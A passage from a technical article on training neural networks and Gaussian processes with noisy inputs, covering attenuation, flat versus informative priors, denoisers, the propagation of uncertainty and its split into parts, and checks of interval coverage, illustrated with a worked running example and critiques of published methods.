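The average has to be inside the logarithm. In the earlier draw from the running example, the reading is 1.0 and the label is 2.7. If the two sampled inputs are 0.8 and 1.3, the function 2ζ gives 1.6 and 2.6. With σ_y = 0.5, the label's probability density is 0.07 under the first value and 0.78 under the second. The logarithm of the average density is −0.85. Averaging the two logarithms would instead give −1.45, because the poor fit at 0.8 would lower the result even though the fit at 1.3 is good.

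With a single draw (L = 1), the two calculations are the same, so training amounts to ordinary regression on readings with more noise added. Under the flat prior that Martin and Elster use, the variance of the inputs in the running example would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 and the slope would fall to 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the method would worsen the attenuation it is intended to deal with. More draws reduce this effect, and Martin and Elster use five.

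For q they choose *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's nodes each time it runs. The variation between runs stands in for the uncertainty of the parameters, and the KL term becomes a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. They stress that dropout is only a convenient choice and that other forms of q would work. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of readings and labels.
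2. For each reading, draw five possible true inputs. With a flat prior, these are the reading plus random errors of standard deviation σ_x.
3. Switch off a random selection of nodes, the same selection for all five inputs.
4. Run the five inputs through the network, average the resulting densities of the label, and take the logarithm.
5. Add the penalty and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

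In the 2021 version, training began with σ_x at zero, as for a plug-in network. For their one-input function, Martin and Elster trained this way for 300 of the 1,000 passes through the data, raised σ_x to its full value over the next 20, and used the remaining passes for fine-tuning. The five draws roughly doubled the training time, but the added time was modest, at least for networks of that size. The longest run went from about half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor that was already old by then.

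### What the flat prior does to training

The prior becomes flat as its variance grows without limit. p(x) then stops being a proper distribution, but Martin and Elster prove that it cancels out and that the posterior of the parameters still converges to a sensible limit. However, using the flat prior amounts to treating the sensor's error as Berkson error, which doesn't flatten a straight line, so the model has no attenuation to correct.

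The following figures for the running example are a calculation, not results from Martin and Elster's papers. They assume unlimited data and enough draws for the average inside the logarithm to be exact. Under the flat prior, a line with slope β gives the label at reading x a mean of βx and a variance of 0.25β² + σ_y². In the data, the label has a mean of 1.6x and a variance of 1.05. If σ_y can vary freely, the best fit is β = 1.6, so input noise contributes 0.25 × 1.6² = 0.64 to the variance and output noise contributes the remaining 0.41.

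With a normal prior that matches the true inputs, the mean is 0.8βx and the variance is 0.2β² + σ_y². The best fit then gives the correct values of β = 2, an input share of 0.80 and an output variance of 0.25. The table compares these results with those from the plug-in model and from two procedures Martin and Elster used to set the noise.

| Training method | Slope | Input share | Output variance | Total variance of a new label |
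|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in model | 1.6 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Flat prior, σ_x known, σ_y fitted | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Flat prior, σ_x = σ_y, common value fitted | 1.6 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Flat prior, σ_x known, σ_y reset to the prediction error | 1.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 |
| Matching normal prior, σ_x known, σ_y fitted | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

The row with σ_x = σ_y corresponds to the 2021 version with the correct noise ratio. Deming regression would recover a slope of 2 from that ratio, but the flat prior prevents it. Resetting σ_y to the prediction error, as in the revised version, counts the input noise twice, because the model adds the input noise's contribution to an error that already includes it. Training also flattens the slope a little further, which offsets some of the excess variance.

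The flat prior gives the wrong slope but still gives the right prediction when σ_y is fitted. For a reading of 2, it takes the average true input to be 2 and multiplies by a slope of 1.6, which gives the correct 3.2. The matching prior gets the same answer from an average true input of 1.6 and a slope of 2. Only the uncertainty differs, with a 95% interval of ±1.57 under the flat prior and ±1.75 under the matching one. For a straight line, the ratio of the two input shares is the attenuation factor, here 0.8.

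The flat prior is harmless when the attenuation factor is close to 1. At the σ_x of 0.05 that Martin and Elster assumed for most of their normalised real datasets, the factor is 0.9975, so the choice of prior hardly matters. It also matters little in their simulations, where the true inputs are evenly spread. The predictions of both networks there were mostly closer to the function's value at the reading than to its value at the true input, as expected with so little attenuation.

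When Martin and Elster raised the assumed ratio of σ_x to σ_y in their 2021 experiments, the learned σ_y also fell, so more of the noise was attributed to the input and less to the output, as in the table. This shift followed from the assumption and is not evidence that the assumed ratio was correct.

A laboratory that knows the spread of its true inputs can correct for the flat prior in existing software by replacing each reading x with 0.8x and setting the program's input variance to 0.2. The flat prior then gives exactly the same posterior as the matching prior would have. An old statistical method called *regression calibration* also replaces each reading with the expected true input, but otherwise trains as usual. McCoy and colleagues describe it as an approximation that requires the mean and variance of the true inputs and the variance of the errors. For a straight line, it gives the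 correct slope of 2. For a curved function, it leaves out the effect of the remaining variance of 0.2, which Martin and Elster's sampling takes into account.

When a network has many inputs, a simple normal prior may also be too crude. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a prior that treats pixels as independent ignores much of the evidence about a noisy pixel's true value. Faller et al. (2025), in *Deep Errors-in-Variables Using a Diffusion Model*, draw the possible true images from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They report a significant improvement in classifying noisy images, and describe earlier errors-in-variables methods as unable to scale to deep networks or too simplistic to improve predictions. In some cases, training the diffusion model on clean images from a different dataset was enough.

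The improvement is consistent with the optimality of the plug-in network, which holds for unlimited data. A diffusion model adds information about what images look like, which a classifier trained on a limited number of noisy examples might not have learned.

### Adjusting the inputs themselves

Instead of averaging over the true inputs, one can estimate them. Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon (2000), in *Learning neural networks with noisy inputs using the errors-in-variables approach*, observed that most training algorithms used a least-squares cost designed for noisy outputs and known inputs, and proposed an errors-in-variables cost in its place. It treats every true input as another number to adjust during training, and minimises

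Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − ζᵢ)²/σ_x² + (yᵢ − f(ζᵢ))²/σ_y² ]

over the network's parameters and all the ζᵢ together. The first term keeps each estimate close to its reading and the second pulls it towards a value that explains the label. For the pair with reading 1.0 and label 2.7, and the function 2ζ, the best compromise is ζ = 1.28. The true input was 1.2.

For a straight line, this is Deming regression. In the running example, it recovers the slope of 2 from unlimited data without any assumption about how the true inputs are spread, as long as both noise levels are correct. Averaging under a flat prior gives a slope of only about 1.64 from the same readings, labels and noise levels. The results differ because averaging produces a probability distribution for the label, whose height falls as its variance, σ_y² + β²σ_x², increases. A steeper slope increases this variance, so averaging penalizes steep slopes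 in a way that the adjusted cost does not.

Because each ζᵢ can be adjusted to fit its own label, the differences that remain after adjustment underestimate the noise. In the running example, the readings differ from the estimated inputs with a variance of 0.20, and the labels differ from the fitted values with a variance of 0.05, when both variances should be 0.25. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem, after a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. More data doesn't solve it, because every new pair adds another unknown, so the noise levels have to come from outside the fit.

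A flexible network makes overfitting more likely, since training can adjust both the function and the estimated inputs to bring them closer together. According to Martin and Elster, Van Gorp and colleagues had to take precautions such as stopping training early. The method used by Van Gorp and colleagues reduced bias in the network's parameters, at least when each true input had repeated readings, but they did not calculate uncertainties. Martin and Elster considered a Bayesian version but left it for future work because of the extra computation and the risk of overfitting.

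Ting's LatentNN is a modern version of the same idea, in which the user supplies both σ_x and σ_y. It corrects the bias best when the errors are less than about half the spread of the true inputs. The running example is at that limit.

Adjustment works only during training, because a new reading has no label to adjust it with. Feeding the raw reading into the corrected network gives 2x, which is less accurate on average than the plug-in prediction. To get back to 1.6x, the laboratory still needs the distribution of the true inputs as a prior.

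McCoy and colleagues avoid the problem of shrunken residuals by drawing the true inputs at random instead of choosing the best ones. Their algorithm alternates between updating the trees and drawing each ζᵢ from its distribution given the reading, the label and a normal prior. For the pair above, with the function and noise levels known, this distribution has a mean of 1.22 and a variance of 0.048. The variance is much smaller than the 0.2 from the reading alone because the label also gives information about the true input. The method has an extra unknown for every example, so it takes longer to run than ordinary trees, and the difference grows with more data. In their one-dimensional simulations, it reduced the error in the inputs by a factor of about 0.8.

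*Training of Neural Networks with Uncertain Data* (Luttner, 2023) describes a method for inputs that come with a probability distribution of any shape. The method divides the input space into regions and trains a separate network, or "expert", for each. An uncertain example goes to the region that contains most of its probability, and that region's expert trains on the most probable value there. Another network learns to combine the experts, using the share of the probability that falls in each region.

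Luttner calls the input noise aleatoric and assumes the labels are exact, the reverse of the standard split in deep learning. The approach can help when an input's distribution has several peaks. But when errors are normal and centred on the reading, the most probable value is usually the reading itself, so the experts train on much the same data as a plug-in network and would show the same attenuation.

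### Learning a denoiser

*DnNP* (Denoising Neural Processes) trains a second network to estimate the true inputs. It extends *neural processes*, which learn from many small, related datasets. Given some labelled "context" points from a new dataset, a neural process summarizes the function behind them and uses the summary to predict the labels of "target" points. DnNP adds a denoiser, a small network that turns each reading into a probability distribution for its true input. The rest of the model then uses samples from this distribution.

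The training objective has four terms. One measures how well the model predicts the target labels from the denoised inputs, and another measures how consistent those inputs are with the readings and the stated sensor noise. The other two are KL terms. One keeps the denoiser close to the prior for true inputs, and the other keeps the summary of the whole dataset close to the summary formed from the context points alone. Each training step uses one draw of the denoised inputs, so training takes about as long as for an ordinary neural process.

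That shortcut can make the fitted slope too small, as the running example shows. Suppose there is only one function to learn, and the denoiser already gives the exact posterior, with mean 0.8x and variance 0.2. Its draws have a variance of 1, like the true inputs, but their covariance with the labels is 1.6 instead of 2, because the denoiser uses only the reading and not the label. The best-fitting slope on these draws is therefore 1.6. The denoiser multiplies a new reading by 0.8 again, so the average prediction is 1.28x instead of 1.6x. Training the denoiser at the same time, with all terms at full weight and σ_y fitted, raises this to only about 1.37x. Martin and Elster avoid this kind of attenuation by averaging inside the logarithm, if there are enough draws. McCoy and colleagues avoid it by using the label when drawing inputs.

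In practice, *DnNP* tunes the weight of the denoiser's KL term on validation data. A low weight narrows the draws and reduces the extra attenuation, but the denoiser's spread then no longer measures the uncertainty of the true input. In the running example, a weight of 0.1 would give a variance of 0.024 instead of 0.2, ignoring the influence of the labels. A laboratory therefore shouldn't use a denoiser tuned this way to estimate the input's share of the uncertainty.

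*DnNP* supports the approach with a theorem about plug-in models whose output variance is fixed at σ_y². If v is the real variance of the label at a given reading, the KL divergence from the real distribution to any such model is at least

½ (v/σ_y² − 1 − log(v/σ_y²))

In the running example, v is 1.05 and σ_y² is 0.25, so the ratio is 4.2 and the loss is about 0.88 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The real distribution therefore gives a typical label about 2.4 times the probability density that the plug-in model does. *DnNP* also derives an approximation for small input noise, but at this noise level it gives 2.56 nats, almost three times the actual loss.

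The theorem is correct, but it assumes a fixed output variance, and few people would use such a model. A plug-in network normally learns its output variance from the data. In the running example it would learn 1.05, the ratio would be 1, and the loss would disappear. With a curved function some loss can remain, because the labels at a given reading need not follow a normal distribution. *DnNP* mentions the fixed variance in its abstract but not in its conclusion, which attributes the loss to plug-in models in general. The formulas used to score its experiments also allow the standard deviation to differ between points, so the theorem may not describe the ordinary neural processes in those experiments.

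A companion theorem shows that a DnNP model can match the best possible prediction if its function and denoiser are both exactly right. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right ones, and the calculation above suggests that it may not.

The experimental results look much better than the theory suggests. The main test used hourly measurements of fine particles in the air from 34 sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, between May and September 2024. The networks predicted pollution at sensors excluded from training. The noisy inputs were temperature and relative humidity, with errors of 0.2 °C and 1.8% taken from the manufacturer's specifications. The table gives averages over five runs. Prediction errors are on a logarithmic scale, and always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.776.

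| Inputs besides location | Typical error, ordinary neural process | Typical error, DnNP | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary | Negative log-likelihood, DnNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 0.457 | 0.320 | 1.098 | 0.296 |
| Temperature | 0.439 | 0.337 | 1.038 | 0.363 |
| Both | 0.430 | 0.348 | 0.925 | 0.351 |

On a second dataset, air pressure at 29 Californian weather stations, DnNP also had the smaller typical error with all three sets of inputs and the better likelihood with two of them.

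The 19 to 30% reductions in typical error are useful whatever their cause, but they probably don't come mainly from correcting sensor noise. Even if temperatures varied between sensors with a standard deviation of only 1 °C, an error of 0.2 °C would flatten a straight-line relationship by just 4%. The denoiser's corrections were also small. More likely, training on slightly randomised inputs reduced the error by preventing overfitting. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little noise to a network's inputs during training acts like a penalty on steep functions.

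An experiment on handwritten digits gives more reason for doubt. The networks had to complete an image from a sample of its pixels, whose stated positions contained errors. An ordinary neural process had a typical error of 0.141 when the positions were exact. When they were off by an average of only a fiftieth of a pixel, its error rose to 0.243 and the classification accuracy of the completed digits fell from 71% to 21%. A displacement this small destroys almost no information about the image, so something else must have gone wrong in training the ordinary network. DnNP's advantage in this test (an error of 0.148 and an accuracy of 66%) therefore can't be attributed to its treatment of input noise.

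*DnNP* reports that the method tolerates a wrong value of σ_x. In a simulation with a true σ_x of 0.3, assumed values from half to twice that gave typical errors between 0.363 and 0.406. The true value gave 0.373, which was not the lowest, but the differences were within the variation between runs. This confirms that prediction error is a poor guide to σ_x. Someone who only wants to predict labels can be less careful about the value than someone who wants the uncertainty of f(ζ).

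When Martin and Elster tried to learn σ_x during training, it shrank to zero, but in *DnNP* it did not, and the learned value rose with the true one. The prior on the true inputs probably explains the difference. If the true inputs have a known variance of 1 and the readings have a variance of 1.25, the remaining 0.25 must come from the sensor. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed spread of the true inputs.

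The denoiser also processes each reading separately, so it can't detect related errors, such as when heat from one sunny wall raises several temperature readings at once. *DnNP* acknowledges that such shared errors occur in both of its sensor applications and proposes a denoiser that processes all the readings together.

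## Computing the uncertainty of a prediction and dividing it

Suppose the laboratory has trained its network and has a new reading x. It wants to state f(ζ) with an uncertainty, but it doesn't know the true input ζ, and it usually doesn't know the parameters exactly. The most direct way to allow for both is to try many plausible values of each.

### Sampling true inputs and parameters

Martin and Elster use this procedure:

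1. Draw L possible true inputs from the distribution of ζ given the reading.
2. Draw K sets of parameters from the approximate posterior q(θ).
3. Run every true input through the network with every set of parameters, which gives L × K outputs.
4. Report the mean of the outputs as the prediction, m, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, u.

In the running example, only the true input varies. For a reading of 1.0, doubling each draw of ζ gives outputs with mean 1.6 and variance 0.80, the same values as before.

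Anyone who copies the algorithm from the paper should correct one formula. Both versions print the standard deviation as

u = (1/(LK − 1)) √( Σ (output − m)² )

but the factor 1/(LK − 1) belongs inside the square root:

u = √( Σ (output − m)² / (LK − 1) )

Martin and Elster evaluated their networks with five true inputs and 100 sets of parameters, which gives 500 outputs. The printed formula would then make u about 22 times too small, and a 95% interval would contain the underlying value only about 7% of the time. Their reported intervals contained it far more often, so the error is almost certainly a misprint and not a mistake in their software.

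However, five true inputs are too few, because the printed algorithm reuses the same five for all 100 sets of parameters and so estimates the input's share of the variance from only five values. Five draws scatter less around their own mean than around the true mean, and dividing by 499 does not correct for this. In the running example, the calculated variance would average 0.64 instead of 0.80, and individual results would typically differ from that average by about 0.45. With 200 true inputs, the bias almost disappears and the standard deviation is usually within about 5% of the right value. A laboratory that needs only the total uncertainty can draw a new true input with each set of parameters, so that 500 runs use 500 different true inputs.

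### Dividing the variance

Martin and Elster divide u² using the law of total variance, the rule behind Gruber and colleagues' formula for the label:

u² = E_ζ[ Var_θ( f_θ(ζ) ) ] + Var_ζ( E_θ[ f_θ(ζ) ] )

The subscripts show what varies. The first term, which Martin and Elster call epistemic, is the variance of the outputs across the sets of parameters at each true input, averaged over the true inputs. The second term, which they call aleatoric, is the variance across the true inputs after the outputs are averaged over the parameters.

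For example, let f = θζ, where the slope θ is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5 and the true input ζ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The slope has mean 2, the true input has mean 1, and both have variance 0.25. Any other independent distributions with these means and variances would give the same results.

| | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1.5 | Mean of row | Variance of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5625 |
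| θ = 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.5625 |
| Mean of column | 1 | 3 | | |
| Variance of column | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | | |

The four outputs have mean 2 and variance 1.3125. Martin and Elster's formula splits this variance by column. The average of the column variances, 0.3125, is the epistemic part, and the variance of the column means, 1.0, is the aleatoric part. One can equally well split the variance by row. The row variances come from the input, and their average, 1.0625, is then the aleatoric part. The row means differ because of the slope, and their variance is the epistemic part, which falls from 0.3125 to 0.25 while the total stays the same.

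The difference of 0.0625 is the product of the two variances, as the full formula shows:

Var(θζ) = E[θ]² Var(ζ) + E[ζ]² Var(θ) + Var(θ) Var(ζ) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625

The last term exists because the effect of an input error depends on the slope, which is uncertain. The term comes from the input and the parameters jointly. It counts toward the parameters' share in Martin and Elster's order and toward the input's share in the reverse order.

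Martin and Elster define aleatoric uncertainty as what remains even with an infinite training set, which favours the reverse order. With such a training set, the slope would be known, leaving a variance of 0.5625 if it is 1.5 and 1.5625 if it is 2.5. The average is 1.0625, not 1.0. The standard deep-learning split also uses the reverse order, since its aleatoric part is the average of the individual networks' variances. Martin and Elster's order is suited to finding how much uncertainty would remain, on average, with a perfect sensor, which is 0.3125 here.

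Learning the slope would lower the variance by 0.25 on average, learning the true input by 1.0, and learning both by 1.3125. These are the useful figures for a laboratory choosing what to buy. The laboratory could report the shared 0.0625 separately, or at least state which order it used. How it assigns the shared term hardly matters when the parameters are well known. If the standard deviation of the slope were 10% of its mean, the shared term would be only 1% of the input's term. Far from the training data, where networks often disagree, the shared term can be much larger.

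None of these terms includes output noise. If the user wants to predict a new label, its variance is

u² + σ_y²

With an output variance of 0.25, the total in this example would be 1.5625. A user who wants f(ζ) leaves σ_y² out, and one who wants the actual value for an item adds only the part of σ_y² that is real variation between items. If the input noise shrinks to zero, u² contains only parameter uncertainty, and adding σ_y² gives the standard deep-learning split.

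### The gradient approximation

Running a large network thousands of times for every prediction may be too slow. For small input noise there is a shortcut that needs only the slope of the function. Let a and s² be the mean and variance of the true input given the reading, which are 0.8x and 0.2 in the running example. Near a, a smooth function is almost a straight line:

f(ζ) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(ζ − a)

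Here f′(a) is the slope at a. The only random quantity on the right is ζ, so

Var(f(ζ)) ≈ f′(a)² s²

For f(ζ) = 2ζ this gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.80, which is exact because the function is a straight line. With several inputs, the slope becomes the gradient, which contains one slope for each input. If the input errors are independent, we multiply each input's variance by its squared slope and add the products. Metrologists call this formula the law of propagation of uncertainty. Software for training networks already calculates gradients, so the approximation takes little more computation than the prediction itself.

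The slope and the variance have to come from the same model. Someone with an ordinary plug-in network might multiply its squared slope by the sensor's error variance. In the running example, that gives 1.6² × 0.25 = 0.64, which is too low because attenuation has flattened the slope. Using the correct slope of 2 with the sensor's variance gives 1.00, which is too high because it leaves out the information about ζ available from the population.

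The approximation fails where the function bends within the range of plausible true inputs. It is worst at the peak of a curve, where the slope is zero. For example, if f(ζ) = 1 − ζ², which peaks at zero, and ζ is normal with mean a and variance s² = 0.2, the exact variance of f(ζ) is 4a²s² + 2s⁴. The approximation omits the last term.

| Mean of the true input, a | Approximate variance | Exact variance |
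|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

At the peak, the approximation gives a prediction of 1 with no uncertainty, but f(ζ) actually averages 0.8 and has a standard deviation of 0.28. Even this standard deviation can mislead, because the usual interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from 0.25 to 1.35, and f(ζ) can never exceed 1. Martin and Elster mention that one can report quantiles of the sampled outputs instead. Here, the highest 95% of the outputs lie between 0.23 and 1, a more sensible interval because it excludes impossible values above 1.

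The approximation can also be far too high. For example, tanh(10ζ) has slope 10 at zero, so with s² = 0.2 the approximate variance there is 10² × 0.2 = 20. The function stays between −1 and 1, so its actual variance cannot exceed 1.

Many networks consist entirely of linear pieces because they use functions such as the Leaky ReLU, which multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by a small constant. Adams and Venturi (2026) note in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* that the approximation is exact when the input error stays within one piece. In their earlier work, it remained accurate for fairly large errors that crossed into other pieces. But the network's second derivative is zero inside every piece, so it doesn't show whether the function bends nearby. A safer check is to compare the approximation with the network's outputs for a few hundred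 sampled inputs.

### Wright's error bars

In the 1990s, Bayesian researchers added a term for input noise to the error bars of neural networks. *Neural network regression with input uncertainty* (Wright, 1998) starts from the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior of the parameters with a normal distribution centred on its peak. For small, symmetric input noise, the term added to the usual Bayesian error bar depends on the variance of the noise. By the argument above, this term must equal, to first order, the squared gradient times that variance.

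Wright also treated the true inputs as unknowns and sampled them together with the network's weights by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that steps through possible values and visits the more probable ones more often. Sampling both recovered the regression on the noiseless input without the bias that input noise normally causes. Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000), in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, tested the approach on a noisy sine wave and on satellite radar data used to estimate winds at the sea surface. They concluded that it could be possible to train an accurate model from less accurate data.

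The extra error term takes little computation, but the rest of Wright's calculation takes a lot. Martin and Elster note that the Laplace version requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives with respect to all the parameters. For a network with 300,000 parameters, that matrix has 90 billion entries. Martin and Elster therefore used variational inference, but they could have kept the gradient term, which doesn't need this matrix.

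### Gaussian processes with noisy inputs

Much of the later work on this approximation used Gaussian processes instead of neural networks. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and nearby inputs usually have similar values. Given data, it provides a mean g(x) and a variance v(x) for the function at each input x. The variance v(x) corresponds to parameter uncertainty in a network and typically increases with distance from the data.

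Girard, Rasmussen and Murray-Smith (2002), in *Gaussian Process priors with Uncertain Inputs*, worked out the prediction at an uncertain input. They obtained the variance

E[v(ζ)] + Var(g(ζ))

which has the same form, in the same order, as Martin and Elster's formula of 2021. A first-order expansion of g and a second-order expansion of v then turn it into

v(a) + ½ v″(a) s² + g′(a)² s²

The last term is again the squared gradient times the input variance. The middle term depends on the curvature of v, so input noise can also change the "epistemic" part of the total.

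The middle term can be negative. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* uses formulas from Girard's work to show that adding input noise may reduce the output uncertainty far from the data. Suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 before any observation, its values are correlated over distances of about 1 (the "length scale"), and the only observation is an exact value of 0. At a point 2 away from this observation, the function has a variance of 0.98. If the input scatters around that point with a variance of 1, the output variance falls to 0.85, because some of the possible inputs lie close to the observation. Since a larger input error can lower the total uncertainty in this way, the total alone is a poor measure of how good the sensor is.

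Girard and colleagues warned that the first-order approximation leaves the mean unchanged, which is wrong where g is strongly curved unless the input variance is very small. They fitted a Gaussian process to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(x)/x. For an input with mean −3 and variance 1, the average prediction over 100 sampled inputs was 0.16, while the curve's value at −3 is 0.05. In the related conference paper *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues used exact formulas for the mean and variance. These formulas exist if the input is normal and the process uses the common Gaussian-shaped correlation function. They performed better than the expansions when forecasting a chaotic series 100 steps ahead.

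These calculations allow for noise in the new input but assume that the training inputs are exact. McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, extended the idea to training. They treat each training input as exact but raise the output variance at that point to

σ_y² + g′(x)² σ_x²

This is circular because the fit depends on the noise, which depends on the slope of the fit. McHutchon and Rasmussen first fit an ordinary Gaussian process, calculate its slope at every training point and add the extra variance. They then adjust the noise levels and other settings to make the data as probable as possible, and can repeat this with the new slopes. Accounting for the full uncertainty of the slope took much longer and gave no significant improvement.

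Their test function was close to a square wave, flat in most places and steep in between. They generated 60 points with σ_x = 0.3 and σ_y = 0.05, and the method estimated 0.305 and 0.052. An ordinary Gaussian process estimated the output noise at 0.16, because it had to account for the scatter on the steep parts with one noise level for the whole curve. The predicted means were similar, so most of the improvement was in the uncertainties, which became small on the flat parts and large on the steep ones.

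The method can separate the two noises here because the slope varies, as in the earlier saturating-sensor example. On a straight line, the extra variance is the same everywhere, and McHutchon and Rasmussen note that their model is then essentially an ordinary Gaussian process. The method would not help in the running example. *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) has since applied the correction to estimating physical quantities from sensor signals, and *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) has extended it from regression to classification.

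### Networks that take their own outputs as inputs

A forecasting model often predicts one step ahead and then uses its prediction as the input for the next step. Even if the first input is exact, every later input is uncertain. When Girard and colleagues forecast a simulated chemical process ten steps ahead, the error bars were unrealistically small if they passed on only the mean of each prediction, and much more realistic if they also passed on the variance.

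With neural networks, passing on the variance of each prediction is not quite enough. Adams and Venturi apply the gradient approximation to the input and the parameters together. For one input and one parameter, the variance after a step is

f_ζ² Var(ζ) + f_θ² Var(θ) + 2 f_ζ f_θ Cov(ζ, θ)

where f_ζ and f_θ are the slopes with respect to the input and the parameter. In the earlier example of f = θζ, the input and the slope are independent, so the covariance is zero and the formula gives 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The approximation drops the shared 0.0625, and with it the question of which order to use.

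When the output becomes the next input, the covariance between the input and the parameters becomes nonzero, because the same unknown parameters act at every step. If the slope is higher than expected, the next input will probably be too high. In the example, applying f twice gives θ²ζ. After the first step, the output has variance 1.25 and covariance 0.25 with θ. After the second step, the formula gives a variance of 8. Ignoring the covariance would give 6, which is a quarter too low, and the error can build up as the forecast continues.

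Adams and Venturi tested this on two chaotic systems, including Lorenz-63, three equations derived from a simplified model of convection. A single normal distribution, updated at each step, first overestimated the variance and then became unstable at around time 2. They count the system as predictable until an initial error has grown a hundredfold, which should take until about time 5.1. To fix the instability, they instead use many points, each with its own small normal distribution. The gradient formulas update each distribution for several steps, then a random draw from it becomes the new point and its variance returns to zero. With 1,000 points and a draw every 20 steps, this closely matched the mean and spread of 3,000 simulations with the full network.

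If the interval between draws is too long, the variances grow beyond the range where the approximation works. If it is too short, the method keeps discarding the covariance between the input and the parameters and underestimates the uncertainty.

That covariance also takes a lot of memory to store. The other system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which Adams and Venturi represented with 200 variables and a network of about 300,000 parameters. Storing the covariances for only 100 points took about 48 GB, and a forecast of 500 steps took about 13 hours. Forecasts that left the covariances out substantially underestimated the variance.

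The 3,000 benchmark simulations are a simpler method. They follow the sampling procedure from the start of this section, except that each run keeps the same parameters throughout. This accounts for the covariance automatically, with no matrix to store or interval to tune, so direct sampling looks like the better choice unless the network is very slow to run. Adams and Venturi took the parameter uncertainty from fluctuations late in training and, for Lorenz-63, multiplied it by 100 to make its effect noticeable. Their experiments therefore test how well their method carries a given uncertainty forward, but not whether that uncertainty was realistic.

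### Errors in discrete inputs

A normally distributed error makes no sense for an input that can only be positive or negative, such as a medical test result. And when the prediction is a class instead of a number, variance is no longer the natural summary of its uncertainty. Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deal with both problems in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs*. They wanted to predict whether tuberculosis patients in Moldova would be cured, using records that included the result of a smear test, a cheap and fast test for the bacteria. The smear test correctly clears 98% of negative cases but detects only 64% of positive ones. A culture test is much more accurate but takes about eight weeks.

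Their method replaces the average over a continuous range of true inputs with a sum over the possible true values. For each possible value, it takes the network's probability of a cure, averaged over plausible parameters, and multiplies it by the probability of that true value given the test result. The sum is the overall probability of a cure. The uncertainty is then

1 − (probability of the most likely class)

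which, for two classes, runs from 0 to 0.5. If the probabilities are right, it is the chance that the predicted class is wrong.

An invented patient shows the calculation. Suppose the network gives a 90% chance of a cure if the patient is truly negative and 30% if truly positive. The smear test is negative. If 20% of such patients are truly positive, Bayes' theorem gives an 8.4% chance that this patient is positive despite the result. The overall chance of a cure is

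0.916 × 0.90 + 0.084 × 0.30 = 0.85

so the uncertainty is 0.15. Taking the test result at face value would give 0.10.

The 20% matters as much here as the spread of true inputs did in the running example. If half of such patients were infected, the same negative smear would leave a 27% chance of infection, and the uncertainty would be 0.26. Kheirandish and colleagues assume that the probability of each true value given the test result is known. A test's published accuracy gives only the probability of each result given the true value, so a user also needs to know how common the disease is among similar patients.

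Kheirandish and colleagues approximate the sum instead of calculating it directly. They take the mean and variance of the scores that the network produces just before it converts them to probabilities, and apply a second-order approximation to the conversion. This adds an error and saves little computation. The method has already run the network for every possible true value and every set of parameters, so converting each score to a probability and averaging the results would take hardly any more work. For the invented patient, the approximation is close, giving a 0.845 chance of a cure instead of 0.850. If half of similar patients were positive, it would give 0.71 instead of 0.74.

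They compare the uncertainty with and without the input error to find patients for whom a wrong smear result could change the prediction. If the two are close, a smear error probably wouldn't change the prediction, and the doctor may not need to wait for a culture. A large difference suggests that the true result matters, but does not show whether it would correct the prediction or make it wrong. In their data, predictions made nine months into treatment were more sensitive to smear errors than earlier ones.

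The value of waiting can also be calculated more directly. If the invented patient turned out to be truly negative, the chance of a wrong prediction would be 10%, and if truly positive, the network would predict no cure and be wrong 30% of the time. The probability-weighted average is 11.7%, compared with 15.0% now, so a perfect culture test would reduce the chance of a wrong prediction by about 3 percentage points. Entropy gives a similar division. The total for this patient is 0.61 bits, of which learning the true test result would remove about 0.11 on average.

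Kheirandish and colleagues call input error epistemic if repeated measurements help reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. They assume that the input error in their own study is aleatoric, which is an odd choice for a study about when to order a better test.

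## Checking the stated uncertainty against known answers

The obvious way to check a 95% interval is to count how often it contains its target value, a share called its *coverage*. For an interval around f(ζ), this requires the true value of f(ζ), which is known only in simulations. Researchers have therefore tested these methods mainly on invented functions, adding noise of a known size to the inputs and labels.

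### Two meanings of coverage

Even with known answers, the result depends on which cases one counts. In the running example with the slope known, the frequentist interval for f(ζ) is 2x ± 1.96, and the Bayesian one, which uses the spread of the true inputs, is 1.6x ± 1.75. Their coverage depends on the group of items:

| Items counted | Coverage of 2x ± 1.96 | Coverage of 1.6x ± 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
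| Whole population | 95% | 95% |
| True input of 0 | 95% | 97% |
| True input of 2 | 95% | 88% |
| Reading of 0 | 97% | 95% |
| Reading of 2 | 90% | 95% |

The 88% comes from items whose underlying value is 4. Their readings average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 1.6x averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The interval contains 4 only if 1.6x is between 2.25 and 5.75, which happens for 88% of the readings. The 90% comes from items with a reading of 2. Their underlying values average 3.2, but the interval centred on 2x runs from 2.04 to 5.96 and misses many of the lower ones.

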